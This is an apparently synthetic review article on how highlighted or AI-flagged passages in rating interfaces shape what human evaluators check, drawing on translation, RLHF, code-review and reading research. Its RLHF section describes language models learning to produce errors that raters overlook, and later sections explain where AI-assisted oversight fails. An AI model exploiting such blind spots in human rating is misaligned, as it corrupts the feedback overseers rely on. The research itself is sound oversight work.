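# Highlighted and Flagged Passages in Rating Interfaces: Effects on What Human Evaluators Check

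## Flagged passages in rating interfaces and the claim about their effect

A flagged passage is text that a rating interface singles out for the rater by colour, underlining, a box or a quoted excerpt. Developers of language models (AI systems that write text) pay people to judge their systems' output. In a growing number of these jobs, another AI model reads the text and marks passages that look wrong before the rater sees it.

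Developers add the marks to save time and to help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss. But raters who look hard at the marked passages may skim the rest and believe it is sound. How much this matters depends a good deal on how many errors the marking system finds.

### What a rater does and where the scores go

In a typical job, a rater reads a prompt and several answers and decides which answer is best. Developers use these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected prompts and responses. They then use the raters' comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how strongly people would prefer it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with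 a penalty that keeps it from drifting far from its state after the first stage.

In that last stage the reward model scores the answers, so answers with errors that raters habitually overlook keep scoring well. If answers that cite an invented court case keep winning comparisons because nobody looks the case up, the reward model learns to favour such answers, and the language model learns to write them.

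Raters also work to a standard that someone else sets. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote the labelling instructions themselves, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and applied a "soft" rejection to labellers who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Raters can apply such a standard only to errors they notice, and errors get harder to notice as models improve. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that OpenAI built a model to help its raters because ChatGPT's mistakes had become subtler and harder for them to spot.

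Machine translation research uses a more detailed procedure. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score, usually by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation, drops the error type and asks raters to finish by giving their own score from 0 to 100. Research teams use the scores to rank translation systems and decide which to deploy. Under the MQM formula, an error that the rater does not mark does not lower the system's score.

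### Kinds of mark

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) describe a mark as having a start and end point in the text, a category such as "major error", and optionally a reason. Interfaces differ in how much of this they show.

In pre-filled error marking, the rater receives a document with suspected errors already marked and edits the marks. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* with professional translators working from English into German. The marks came from GEMBA, a system that prompts the language model GPT-4 to list errors. The translators could delete a mark, move it, change its severity or add their own, and then gave the final score without help. The researchers wanted a system that marks too much rather than too little, because deleting a wrong mark takes less effort than searching a whole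 translation for a missed error. Time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. Time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52, because the translators finished with more than three times as many errors marked.

Uncertainty shading colours a passage according to how unsure a model is about it. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds the separate claims in an answer and gives each an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. In their example, a sentence says that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. "Polish physicist" scores 0.08 and "1901" scores 0.81; she won the physics prize in 1903. An interface can then colour every claim above a threshold, with a lower threshold colouring more claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest about 0.3 for medical or legal review and 0.7 for help with creative writing. Interfaces can also shade single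 tokens (the word fragments a model works with), relations between items, or the whole answer, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares these three in a large experiment.

A critic is an AI model that reads an answer and points out possible errors, usually by quoting a passage and commenting on it. OpenAI gives the example of code meant to keep file access inside one safe directory. The critic highlights the line that checks whether a file path begins with the directory's name, and comments that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. Unlike a coloured span, this kind of comment gives the rater something to test. OpenAI concedes that some mistakes are spread over many parts of an answer. These mistakes have no single passage to highlight, which is a problem for every kind of mark described here.

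*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a task in which people check AI-generated answers against a source document. One version of the interface shows them passages retrieved from that document as evidence. These excerpts made checking faster than the bare document did.

Error spans, uncertainty shading and critic comments are suspicion marks, which indicate that a passage may be wrong. Evidence highlights are support marks, which present a passage as relevant or backed by a source. Unmarked text on a page of suspicion marks looks as if it has passed a check, whereas on a page of support marks it looks irrelevant or unsupported, and the greater risk is that raters accept the marked text too easily. The concern about skimming and misplaced trust applies mainly to suspicion marks.

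### How closely people read

Research on language comprehension gives some reason to doubt that people read everything carefully, and marks would matter less if they did. In 2002 Ferreira and colleagues proposed that readers usually process a sentence only well enough for the task at hand. After reading "While Ana dressed the baby played in the crib", many people believe that Ana dressed the baby, which the grammar rules out. Readers of "The dog was bitten by the man" often think the dog bit the man.

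*Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) collected the 21 studies of healthy adults, published over the following two decades, that cited this proposal and tested its claims directly. The evidence was mixed, but some of it supports the idea that the task determines how deeply people read. In one experiment, people read a word with two meanings, such as "bank", before the context showed which meaning applied. They reliably settled on the right meaning only when the task that followed demanded close reading. The theory concerns single sentences, many of them deliberately tricky, so applying it to a rater halfway through a long answer is an extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one.

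If readers ration their effort, cues about where to direct it will matter, and typography can be such a cue. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2006), in *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, showed people a text twice and sometimes changed a word the second time. Readers noticed the change more often when the text used italics for emphasis. Italics don't signal an error, so a red underline, which does, would plausibly draw at least as much attention.

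### The claim in four parts

Zhang and colleagues put the worry about their own tool plainly: a user "may reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked, which it has not." They offer this as a warning to interface designers. As an empirical claim it has several parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Marks draw attention. Raters look at marked passages sooner, longer or more often than they would have done otherwise.
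2. The extra attention becomes deeper checking. Raters test the marked passage against a source or against what they know, and judge it more accurately.
3. The attention comes out of the unmarked text. Raters check the rest less carefully than they would have done with no marks on the page.
4. Raters trust the unmarked text too much. They believe it to be sound with more confidence than the marking system's performance justifies.

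These effects can occur separately. A rater may look closely at a marked sentence but accept that it is wrong without checking. Marks may save time that the rater then spends on the unmarked paragraphs, so those paragraphs lose no attention. A rater short of time may skip the unmarked paragraphs while knowing that nobody has checked them, which is neglect without misplaced trust. Someone may also read every line at the usual pace and still place too much trust in an unmarked claim.

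### Recall, false flags, compliance and reliance

In an invented example, an AI model writes a profile of a small museum. The profile contains twenty checkable claims, five of which are wrong: the founding year, the architect's name, the number of visitors, the opening hours and a quotation from the director. A marking system (the marker) flags four passages. Three contain the wrong year, architect and visitor count, and the fourth correctly names the museum's first donor.

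Marker recall is the share of real errors that the marker marks, here three out of five, or 0.6. The mark on the donor's name is a false flag. Compliance means acting on a mark, and a rater who strikes out the donor's name without looking it up has complied too readily. Reliance means treating the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing needs checking, as when a rater never checks the quotation because it is unmarked. If that rater would also vouch for the quotation afterwards, the trust is unwarranted.

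The terms compliance and reliance come from research on alarms and other automated aids. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, recommend them because they describe what people visibly do without assuming why they do it. In the studies they review, false alarms mostly weaken compliance, while alarms that fail to sound weaken reliance if the user notices the failure. Raters are unlikely to notice, because those who skip the unmarked text don't see the errors in it and so have no reason to stop skipping.

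Experimenters can measure how often evaluators accept wrong flags by planting fake ones. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators texts with existing error marks to edit, and added fake marks on one or two words that none of three earlier annotators had marked as errors. The translators left 12.8 percent of the fake marks untouched in Chinese–English and 24.8 percent in English–German. A few raters account for much of this. The median rater kept 8.8 percent in Chinese–English and 13.5 percent in English–German, while one English–German rater kept 78.8 percent.

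Marker recall is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what the real errors are. Zhang and colleagues give figures that allow an estimate for the sampling procedure they use to label their training data. The procedure generates twenty further answers to the same question and scores a claim as uncertain when they contradict it. Human annotators, who had to cite an outside source for each judgment, checked 2,000 claims. Of the 291 that the procedure had flagged, 77.7 percent were wrong, compared with 8.6 percent of the rest. It therefore caught about 226 of some 373 errors, a recall of roughly 0.61, and flagged about 4 percent of the correct claims.

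Estimates for translation differ. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, GEMBA marked 1.51 errors per segment, while annotators working unaided marked 0.45, which makes GEMBA look as if it marks errors liberally. Riley and colleagues used GEMBA as one of their two automatic systems, also on translations from the 2023 round of the same competition, and found that their human raters marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems did. For every ten automatic marks, the raters added about 17 errors in Chinese–English and 20 in English–German. If the edited annotations are taken as correct, the systems' recall is a little under 0.3. The same kind of marker can therefore seem to catch most errors or miss many, depending on how strict the human raters are.

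Human raters do not agree closely with each other either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 score of at most 0.51 for the overlap between two human annotators' error spans. (F1 combines precision, the share of one annotator's marks that the other confirms, with recall; 1 would be perfect agreement.) This disagreement makes any recall figure uncertain.

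Zouhar and colleagues report that in 89 percent of the segments where GEMBA marked nothing, the annotators added nothing, and take this as a sign of high recall. This is an unsafe way to measure recall, because annotators who relied on GEMBA's marks would have produced the same number. A check by people who have not seen the marks avoids the problem.

### When marks help overall

Suppose that marks do improve checking where they fall and do damage it elsewhere. Whether raters gain on balance is then a matter of arithmetic. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked it out for radiologists who read breast X-rays with software that highlights suspicious features. They wrote the chance that the reader fails as a weighted average of two cases, one in which the software has highlighted the right feature and one in which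 it has not. Restated as successes, with r for marker recall, m for the detection rate in marked text and u for the rate in unmarked text, the formula is:

total detection = r·m + (1 − r)·u

Let h be the share of errors that raters catch with no marks on the page, m the share of marked errors they catch, and u the share of unmarked errors they catch when other passages are marked. In an invented example, h = 0.50, m = 0.85 and u = 0.30. If the marker's recall r, the share of errors it marks, is 0.6, total detection is 0.51 + 0.12 = 0.63, which is better than with no marks. If r is 0.3, total detection is 0.255 + 0.21 = 0.465, which is worse. The two effects cancel when r = (h − u)/(m − u), which here is 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36.

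Marks cannot reduce the total once r·m exceeds h, which happens at a recall of about 0.59 in the example. Above that recall, raters who ignored the unmarked text completely would still catch more errors than unaided raters do. This favours good markers, but the remaining errors would be exactly those the marker misses, and raters would miss them every time. The marker may also share weaknesses with the model whose answers it marks. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, GEMBA and the raters it assisted both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. The researchers take this as a sign of bias, since GEMBA also runs on GPT-4.

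The formula leaves out false flags, which take up time and lead some raters to reject correct text. It also treats m and u as fixed, though they may change with r. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers may grow less attentive as they come to trust the software, which would lower u as r rises. They also warn that a person misled by a machine may not perform like one who had no machine. So u needs to be measured separately and cannot be assumed equal to h.

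### Errors the marker catches and errors it misses

So far the example has assumed that all errors are equally hard to find. Marked errors may well be the easier ones: a wrong date might attract both the marker and an unaided human, while a subtly misleading summary escapes both. The unaided rate then splits into h₁, for errors the marker catches, and h₂, for errors it misses, with h = r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₂. The change that marks bring about is:

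gain = r·(m − h₁) + (1 − r)·(u − h₂)

The table uses r = 0.6, h = 0.50 and m = 0.85 from the invented example, with the assumption throughout that marks reduce detection in unmarked text to 60 percent of what it would be without them, as in the fall from 0.50 to 0.30. In the last row, recall varies while h and h₁ stay constant.

| | All errors equally hard | Marker catches the easier errors | Marker catches the harder errors |
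|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (unaided, errors the marker catches) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| h₂ (unaided, errors the marker misses) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| u (with marks, unmarked text) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Total detection with marks | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Gain over 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Break-even recall | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

A marker that finds what people would have found anyway loses more than half its value, and its recall must reach 0.47 instead of 0.36 for it to be worth showing. Strigini and colleagues make a similar point with illustrative figures for X-rays. In their example, readers catch 86 percent of easy cancers when the software highlights them and 82 percent when it does not. For difficult cancers, the rates are 60 and 10 percent. Easy cases make up 90 percent of the total, but a tenfold cut in the software's misses on them lowers the overall failure rate only from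 0.189 to 0.187. The same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 0.171.

The split also helps readers of experiments avoid overstating how much marks reduce raters' care. In the middle column, raters catch 12 percent of the errors in unmarked text, compared with an overall unaided rate of 50 percent. Most of that gap exists because the errors in unmarked text are hard to catch. The marks account only for the drop from 20 percent to 12.

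It is unclear which column fits real markers of AI text. Most of the errors that Zhang and colleagues' sampling procedure missed were confident ones, where the model repeated the same false claim across its answers. Some of these may be popular misconceptions that raters share, which would put the procedure in the middle column. Others may be slips that a quick search would expose.

A fair way to test the claim about neglect is to give the same unmarked errors to raters with and without marks elsewhere on the page. Zouhar and colleagues did this by inserting errors and keeping GEMBA's marks off them. Raters with AI marks caught 71 percent of the inserted errors, compared with 56 percent for raters without, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, the errors were glaring, such as a sentence about postponing a meeting that ended in "squirrels are never". In the final scores,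 raters with AI marks did worse, scoring the damaged version below the intact one in 76 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for raters without.

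## What highlighting does to memory and comprehension

Second-hand textbooks often contain a previous owner's highlights, and education researchers have run experiments on the effects of such marks since at least 1938. The marks in these studies are support marks, which indicate important content rather than possible errors. In the usual design, some students read a highlighted text and others read a clean copy, then both groups take a test on the content.

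### Isolation and signalling

One reason highlights might help is the isolation effect, which von Restorff described in 1933. People remember an item better when it stands out from its surroundings. For example, they are more likely to recall the word "cow" from a list of furniture than from a list of farm animals. A highlighted sentence stands out from a page in much the same way. The effect is no reason by itself to expect worse memory for the rest of the list.

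According to signalling theory, writers and teachers use highlights, headings or bold type to show what is relevant, and readers direct their attention accordingly. Readers who trust these signals have a reason to spend less effort on everything else, so they should understand and remember unmarked text less well. The theory also implies that a misplaced highlight will mislead readers, whereas the isolation effect should improve memory for any highlighted text, relevant or not.

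*How task instructions and topic signaling affect text processing* distinguishes two ways of directing a reader's attention. Instructions lead readers to set a goal and look for material that serves it, while visual signals draw their attention without that effort. Raters are subject to both, since their guidelines may require them to check the whole answer while an underline draws their eye to one line.

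Eye-tracking studies confirm that highlights attract the eye. In 2007, Chi and colleagues compared clean text with two kinds of automatic highlighting. About half of all fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell in the highlighted areas, according to the summary in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024). Whether that is a large share depends on how much of the page the highlights covered. The effect may also come only on rereading. When researchers printed single words in blue or underlined them, like web links, readers spent no longer on those words on first reading, but went back and looked at them for longer.

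### Fowler and Barker's experiment

In 1974 Fowler and Barker gave undergraduates about 8,000 words of magazine articles on boredom and city life. One group only read the articles. A second group highlighted whatever they thought important. Each student in a third group received a copy that someone in the second group had highlighted, so this group most resembles raters who see someone else's marks. Everyone had an hour to study. A week later they reviewed their own copies for ten minutes and answered 54 multiple-choice questions.

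Neither highlighting group scored higher overall than the students who had only read. Highlighting improved scores on questions about the highlighted passages, more so for students who had chosen the highlights themselves, but slightly lowered scores on questions about the rest. These effects roughly cancelled out, as they do near the break-even point of the trade-off in the detection formula.

The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because students tend to highlight passages they find clear or striking and might have remembered many of those anyway. The loss was small too, and only 19 students did their own highlighting. The hour was fixed, so any extra minutes on the highlighted passages had to come out of the others. Raters who set their own pace could instead spend longer on the page or finish sooner.

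### Average effects, and a study that found none

Ponce, Mayer and Méndez pooled this research in a 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They took 85 effect sizes from the 36 articles, published between 1938 and 2019, that met their standards of rigour. An effect size here is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores. An effect size of 0.44 means that the average reader of a highlighted text would outscore about two-thirds of the readers of an unhighlighted copy.

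| | Memory | Comprehension | College students | School pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers highlight the text themselves | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Instructor or researcher supplies the highlights | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Ponce and colleagues concluded that readers' own highlighting improves memory but not comprehension, while supplied highlights improve both. But these averages don't separate questions about highlighted passages from questions about the rest. Teachers tend to write tests about the same important points they highlight, so a reader who learned little else could still raise the average.

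Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis also used printed text, as Mason, Ronconi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading*. The one exception found that highlighting one's own text helped less on a screen than in print. Mason and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the situation of raters, who read on screens. University students read a 1,028-word text about stem cells online. Some highlighted it themselves, some received a version highlighted by an expert in text comprehension, and a control group read it without highlighting. All of them answered questions immediately afterward, and 170 of the 192 did so again two weeks later.

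Seventeen questions tested facts stated in the text, eight required readers to connect pieces of information, and four open questions required them to apply what they had learned to new situations. Highlighting had no main effect on any of the three types. On the immediate factual questions, the three groups scored almost the same, with 12.5 correct answers for supplied highlights, 12.6 for the students' own and 12.5 for none.

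This result is weaker evidence against the meta-analysis than it first appears. Mason and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. After two weeks, readers given highlighted text scored 11.0 on the factual questions and the control group scored 10.4, a difference of about a quarter of the typical spread in scores. They also dropped 23 control students who had highlighted or taken notes without being asked to. The remaining controls were therefore no longer a random group and may have been more or less diligent than the students given highlights.

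The number of highlights may also have mattered. The expert marked 34 pieces of information in a text of about a thousand words, and people are less likely to remember marked text when so much is marked that it no longer stands out. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* reports that pupils' own digital highlighting supported comprehension only up to a point. It attributes this to the difficulty of telling important ideas from lesser ones when there are many highlights. This suggests that a marker set to flag a lot will direct raters' attention less sharply, and perhaps also draw less of it away from the remaining text, though the learning studies don't test this directly.

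### Readers who stop and think

Mason and colleagues did find one interaction on the factual questions, involving cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a quick, intuitive answer and work out the right one. They measured it with six puzzles such as this: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

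Students who received highlights answered about 0.58 more questions correctly, out of 17, for each additional puzzle they solved. Mason and colleagues suggest that reflective readers put more effort into the task and so benefit more from the highlights. If so, highlights in a rating interface would give the most help to the raters who need it least.

The experiment does not establish that reflective readers benefit more from supplied highlights than from a plain page. Reflective students in the control group also tended to score higher, by about 0.34 of an answer per puzzle, though this could be chance. The difference between that slope and the slope for students given highlights was far from statistically significant. The interaction came from the contrast with students who did their own highlighting, among whom reflection made no detectable difference.

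The one apparent drawback of supplied highlights was a decline on the open questions, which required students to apply their knowledge. Students with supplied highlights lost about one point out of twelve over the two weeks, while the other two groups hardly changed. Mason and colleagues speculate that ready-made highlights let some students read superficially, so their deeper learning faded. They had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and this is one significant result among many tests, so it needs repeating. Students with supplied highlights also finished reading about a minute sooner on average than the control group, but reading times varied so widely that the gap could easily be due to chance.

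### Badly chosen highlights

In most of these experiments, someone competent had chosen the highlights. Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez reported in 2009 that badly chosen highlights harmed students' comprehension and their metacomprehension, the ability to judge how well they have understood a text.

The later study *Using an Electronic Highlighter to Eliminate the Negative Effects* (Gier, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) gave people passages with no highlights, well-chosen highlights or badly chosen ones, and tested whether using an electronic highlighter themselves would protect them from the negative effects of highlighting. In two similar experiments with 30 students each, readers ran a finger along the text as if it were a highlighter, or used a real blue one. With this active engagement, the harm to comprehension disappeared in both experiments, but metacomprehension, or how well readers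 judged their own understanding, remained poor when the highlights were bad. With so few students, a modest loss of comprehension could have gone unnoticed.

The harm from bad highlights fits signalling theory better than the isolation effect. Readers evidently took the highlights as a guide to what mattered, and understood less when the highlights were wrong. A rater faces a similar problem when a marker flags correct passages and misses real errors. Bad highlights presumably left important passages unmarked, so comprehension may have dropped partly because readers neglected unmarked text.

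### What happened to the rest of the text

Few of these studies measured unmarked text separately. All but one of Mason and colleagues' questions concerned information highlighted in the supplied version, so their results give almost no evidence about unmarked text. In Fowler and Barker's experiment, the loss on unmarked passages was small. Similarly, according to *Processing and learning of enhanced English collocations*, printing collocations (words that habitually go together, such as "heavy rain") in a distinctive style may help language learners learn them, but may also impair their recall of the surrounding text.

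Cashen and Leicht found the opposite in 1970. They gave psychology students magazine articles with five critical statements each, underlined in red for half of the students. Those students did better on exam questions about the underlined statements and about the sentences next to them. This could fit with Fowler and Barker's loss if a mark helps the text beside it, where the reader is already looking, and any harm falls on text further away. Evaluators would then be less likely to overlook an error in the same sentence as a mark than one two paragraphs down. This is a guess, since neither experiment measured distance. The articles also had few marks, which leaves readers plenty of attention for the rest of the text.

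*The effect of highlighting on processing and memory* (Yeari, Oudega and van den Broek, 2017) used eye-tracking to compare how people read a text with its central information highlighted, with its peripheral details highlighted, and with no highlights. Readers went back to the peripheral details less often when the central information was highlighted and more often when the details themselves were. Neither kind of highlighting changed how readers processed the central information or how much of it they recalled.

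So highlighting the main points had no measurable benefit for those points, and it reduced rereading of everything else. A likely reason is that readers were already paying close attention to the main points. In a separate experiment, Yeari, in *Processing and memory of central versus peripheral information*, found that readers spent more time on central than on peripheral information during the first reading, before highlighting was a factor. The equivalent for raters is a marker that mainly flags errors they would have found anyway.

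Peterson's 1992 experiment suggests that marks may also draw attention away from the connections between passages. Trainee teachers studied a 10,000-word history chapter, some underlining as they read. A week later, the groups did equally well on factual questions, but the students who had underlined and then reviewed their own marked copies before the test did worse on questions that required combining information from different parts of the chapter. These students had made the marks themselves, and nobody appears to have repeated the study in this form. Still, finding some errors in AI answers requires comparing passages, as when a figure in the opening paragraph contradicts one near the end, and a rater who moves from mark to mark is less likely to notice them.

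### From studying to rating

The finding that marks draw attention should carry over best, since visual signals attract the eye whatever the reader's purpose. Eye-tracking of code reviewers can test whether this holds for people looking for errors.

The gains in memory and comprehension that Ponce and colleagues report offer only indirect support for the idea that marks lead to deeper checking or better judgements. Students in these experiments had no reason to doubt the text, and highlights encouraged them to accept statements and remember them. A rater can remember that an answer dated Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize to 1901 without having looked up the year. Understanding is closer to what raters need, because it is hard to see that a sentence is wrong without grasping what it claims, but raters can understand many false claims easily without noticing the error.

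Most of the experiments tested learning after the reading was over, sometimes weeks later, whereas raters have the answer in front of them and can look back. This makes the findings on unmarked text harder to apply to rating. A rater may check a sentence properly and forget it within the hour, so worse memory for unmarked text does not prove that it was checked less carefully. The eye-tracking result avoids this problem because eye tracking records what people did while they read. It is the best support in this literature for the claim that marks draw attention away from the rest of the text.

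Even so, students and raters would skip unmarked text for different reasons. A student can sensibly skip material that the exam will probably leave out, but a rater who skips a passage may miss the error that decides which answer is better. Rating guidelines can require a full check, which might reduce the neglect. But suspicion marks, unlike textbook highlights, can make the rest of the page look checked. The learning studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

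These studies are least useful for understanding unwarranted trust. The nearest measure is metacomprehension, which concerns readers' confidence in their own understanding, not in the text. Even that evidence is mixed. Metacomprehension was poor with badly chosen highlights, but Mason and colleagues found that students underestimated their scores to a similar degree with or without highlights. To measure trust in unmarked text, experimenters would have had to ask students whether they believed it and include some false statements.

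## How raters check passages that are marked

A rater who sees a suspicion mark has a reason to doubt the passage, unlike a student reading a highlighted textbook. The rater may compare the passage with its source or look up the claim. The rater may also just look at the passage for longer, or assume it is wrong and move on.

Experimenters can tell these responses apart by planting errors and marking some passages that contain errors and some that don't. Raters who actually check the marked passages should catch more of the marked errors and dismiss the marks on correct passages. Raters who accept every mark will also catch the marked errors, but they will reject the marked correct passages too.

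### Catching marked errors

Some of the best evidence that raters check marked passages more deeply comes from a tool that marks a text and its translation together. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) argued in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* that people can more easily see how two texts differ when the highlights come in matching pairs. If an English sentence calls a song a "national anthem" and the French version has "chant patriotique" (patriotic song), the tool highlights both phrases. If one version adds something, it highlights the addition.

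To find these pairs, the tool first uses a model to score how closely the two sentences match in meaning. It then tries deleting each pair of corresponding phrases in turn and scores what is left. A pair becomes a candidate if deleting it raises the score by more than a set margin. The tool picks the candidate that leaves the highest score, after adjusting the scores to favour short phrases. It adjusts a positive score by multiplying it by e^(−p/s), where p is the length of the deleted phrases and s is the combined length of both sentences, so a pair that takes up a fifth of the text keeps about 82 percent of its score. The tool repeats these steps until the remaining text counts as equivalent or no further deletion helps.

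Briakou and colleagues tested the highlights on bilingual crowd workers in two experiments. In the first, twelve people for each language pair looked for small differences in meaning between English sentences and their French or Spanish translations. Fifteen of the 50 sentence pairs contained one, such as "a senior role" in place of "the title of executive producer". People who saw highlights found more of the differences and raised fewer false alarms. They also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 rather than 0.51 for French and 0.52 rather than 0.33 for Spanish (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The groups were small, and the researchers used a looser significance threshold (p = 0.1) than the customary 0.05.

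The second experiment resembles rating more closely. Participants read English translations of Portuguese texts and reported any errors of meaning as minor or major. Thirty of the 50 translations had no critical error. Ten contained invented, untranslated or mistranslated text, and in another ten the researchers reversed the meaning by changing a word or two, for example from "benefits" to "harms". Five people judged each translation with highlights and five without.

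Highlights significantly raised the share of major errors that people caught. The gain was clearest for the reversed meanings, which people without highlights often overlooked entirely. Highlights did not significantly improve detection of the ten other errors, which people without highlights had usually noticed, though some rated them as minor. The highlights therefore helped most with errors that a quick reader misses. This is the favourable case in the earlier table, where the marker catches the harder errors.

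These gains don't prove that people tested the highlighted phrases. Briakou and colleagues chose error-free translations that their model had already judged equivalent to the source, so highlights probably appeared on correct text less often than in ordinary use. Participants could therefore have scored well by reporting an error wherever they saw a highlight. Still, several noticed that the tool highlighted correct text, so not everyone followed it blindly.

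Professional translators gained less from their highlights. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, recruited 42 of them, 24 for the main experiment, in which they corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts. One group in each language saw no highlights, and the others saw highlights from one of three sources:

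- Consensus highlights covered passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.
- Trained-model highlights came from XCOMET, a model trained on human error marks.
- Uncertainty highlights covered words about which the translation model itself was unsure.

The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and reversed statements. Translators without highlights corrected 44 percent of them, while those with highlights corrected 60 to 63 percent, depending on the source of the highlights.

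The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but the translators who saw them still left 40 percent uncorrected. XCOMET's highlights covered 62 percent of the planted errors, and translators corrected just as many with them. One planted error removed a negation, the type of change that Briakou and colleagues' highlights helped people catch. Two of the six translators with uncertainty highlights corrected it, compared with three of the six without any highlights. A single error is weak evidence, but translators evidently did not always fix the right words when they were marked.

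A likely reason is that the highlights also marked many words that needed no change. These made up most of the uncertainty highlights, which covered 16 percent of the Italian text and 20 percent of the Dutch. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Most translators also said that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the planted errors suggest that they had.

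### Longer looking

Code reviewers look longer at marked passages, but it is less clear whether they check them better. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record the gaze of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages carried a highlighted label saying that an AI tool had generated them and showing the supposed prompt. People had actually written all of the code, which came from two open-source projects, in versions from before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet common.

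The researchers labeled seven passages, from two to 25 lines long, for some reviewers and not for others. They also varied the order of the files. Any difference in how people looked at a passage should therefore come from the label, not the code. The label was not strictly a suspicion mark, since it did not indicate that the code was wrong, but many reviewers distrusted AI code.

The tracker recorded fixations, defined here as pauses of more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. The total fixation time on a passage indicates how long the reader spent processing it. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, and long jumps suggest skimming or skipping.

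Reviewers fixated longer on passages with the AI label. The label added about five seconds on a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on the longest passage. On very short passages it made no meaningful difference. Saccades were between 85 and 110 pixels long with or without the label, and for most passages the difference was two or three pixels. Many reviewers said in interviews that they had read the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had spent more time on it without reading it more closely.

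That conclusion relies heavily on saccade length, which measures how finely people scan a passage, not how well they understand it. A reviewer can stop at one line to work out whether a condition is right without making shorter jumps. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more bugs, although reviewers may also look longer at a bug because they have found it. Seven of the 32 reviewers said they had used the prompt as a requirement and compared the code with it, which is a form of checking.

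Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but they did not score whether reviewers found them. The experiment therefore shows that a label makes reviewers spend more time, but not whether the extra time helps them find more faults.

A larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), did score detection. It showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a single figure attributed to an AI, such as a company's indirect emissions for 2020, and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. The task directs people to one number much as a mark does, but presents it as an AI's answer rather than a suspected error.

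Workers spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and they took about as long when their verdict was right as when it was wrong. Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers caught more of the errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82 percent of errors such as a mixed-up digit and about 77 percent of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though every worker was looking at the right number, with the table below it and the rules on the screen. Marks on a subtle error of reasoning or law may help raters just as little if they cannot tell what would make the passage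 wrong. A critic's comments could help more, since they give a reason for the mark.

### Keeping, deleting and adding marks

When raters start from pre-filled marks, as in the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, their edits are a more direct record of checking. GEMBA, a GPT-4 system, produced the marks from the source text, the translation and one worked example in the target language.

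The translators' time per marked error fell by more than half, but this is weak evidence that they checked faster, because the error count includes marks that GEMBA supplied and the translators left unchanged. Raters who accepted every mark at a glance would spend even less time per marked error.

The translators' changes to the marks are more informative. When GEMBA had marked a single error in a segment, they changed nothing in 62 percent of cases and deleted the mark in 28 percent. They added at least one mark of their own in about a fifth of these segments. Across segments with one to three marks, they deleted roughly a quarter of GEMBA's marks. They changed the severity of a mark in about 12 percent of cases, more often raising it than lowering it.

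Zouhar and colleagues then looked for automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without judging them. If the translators had developed this habit during the session, they would have edited less as it went on. They made about as many edits at the end as at the beginning. This rules out a growing habit, but translators who accepted too much from the start would also have edited at a steady rate.

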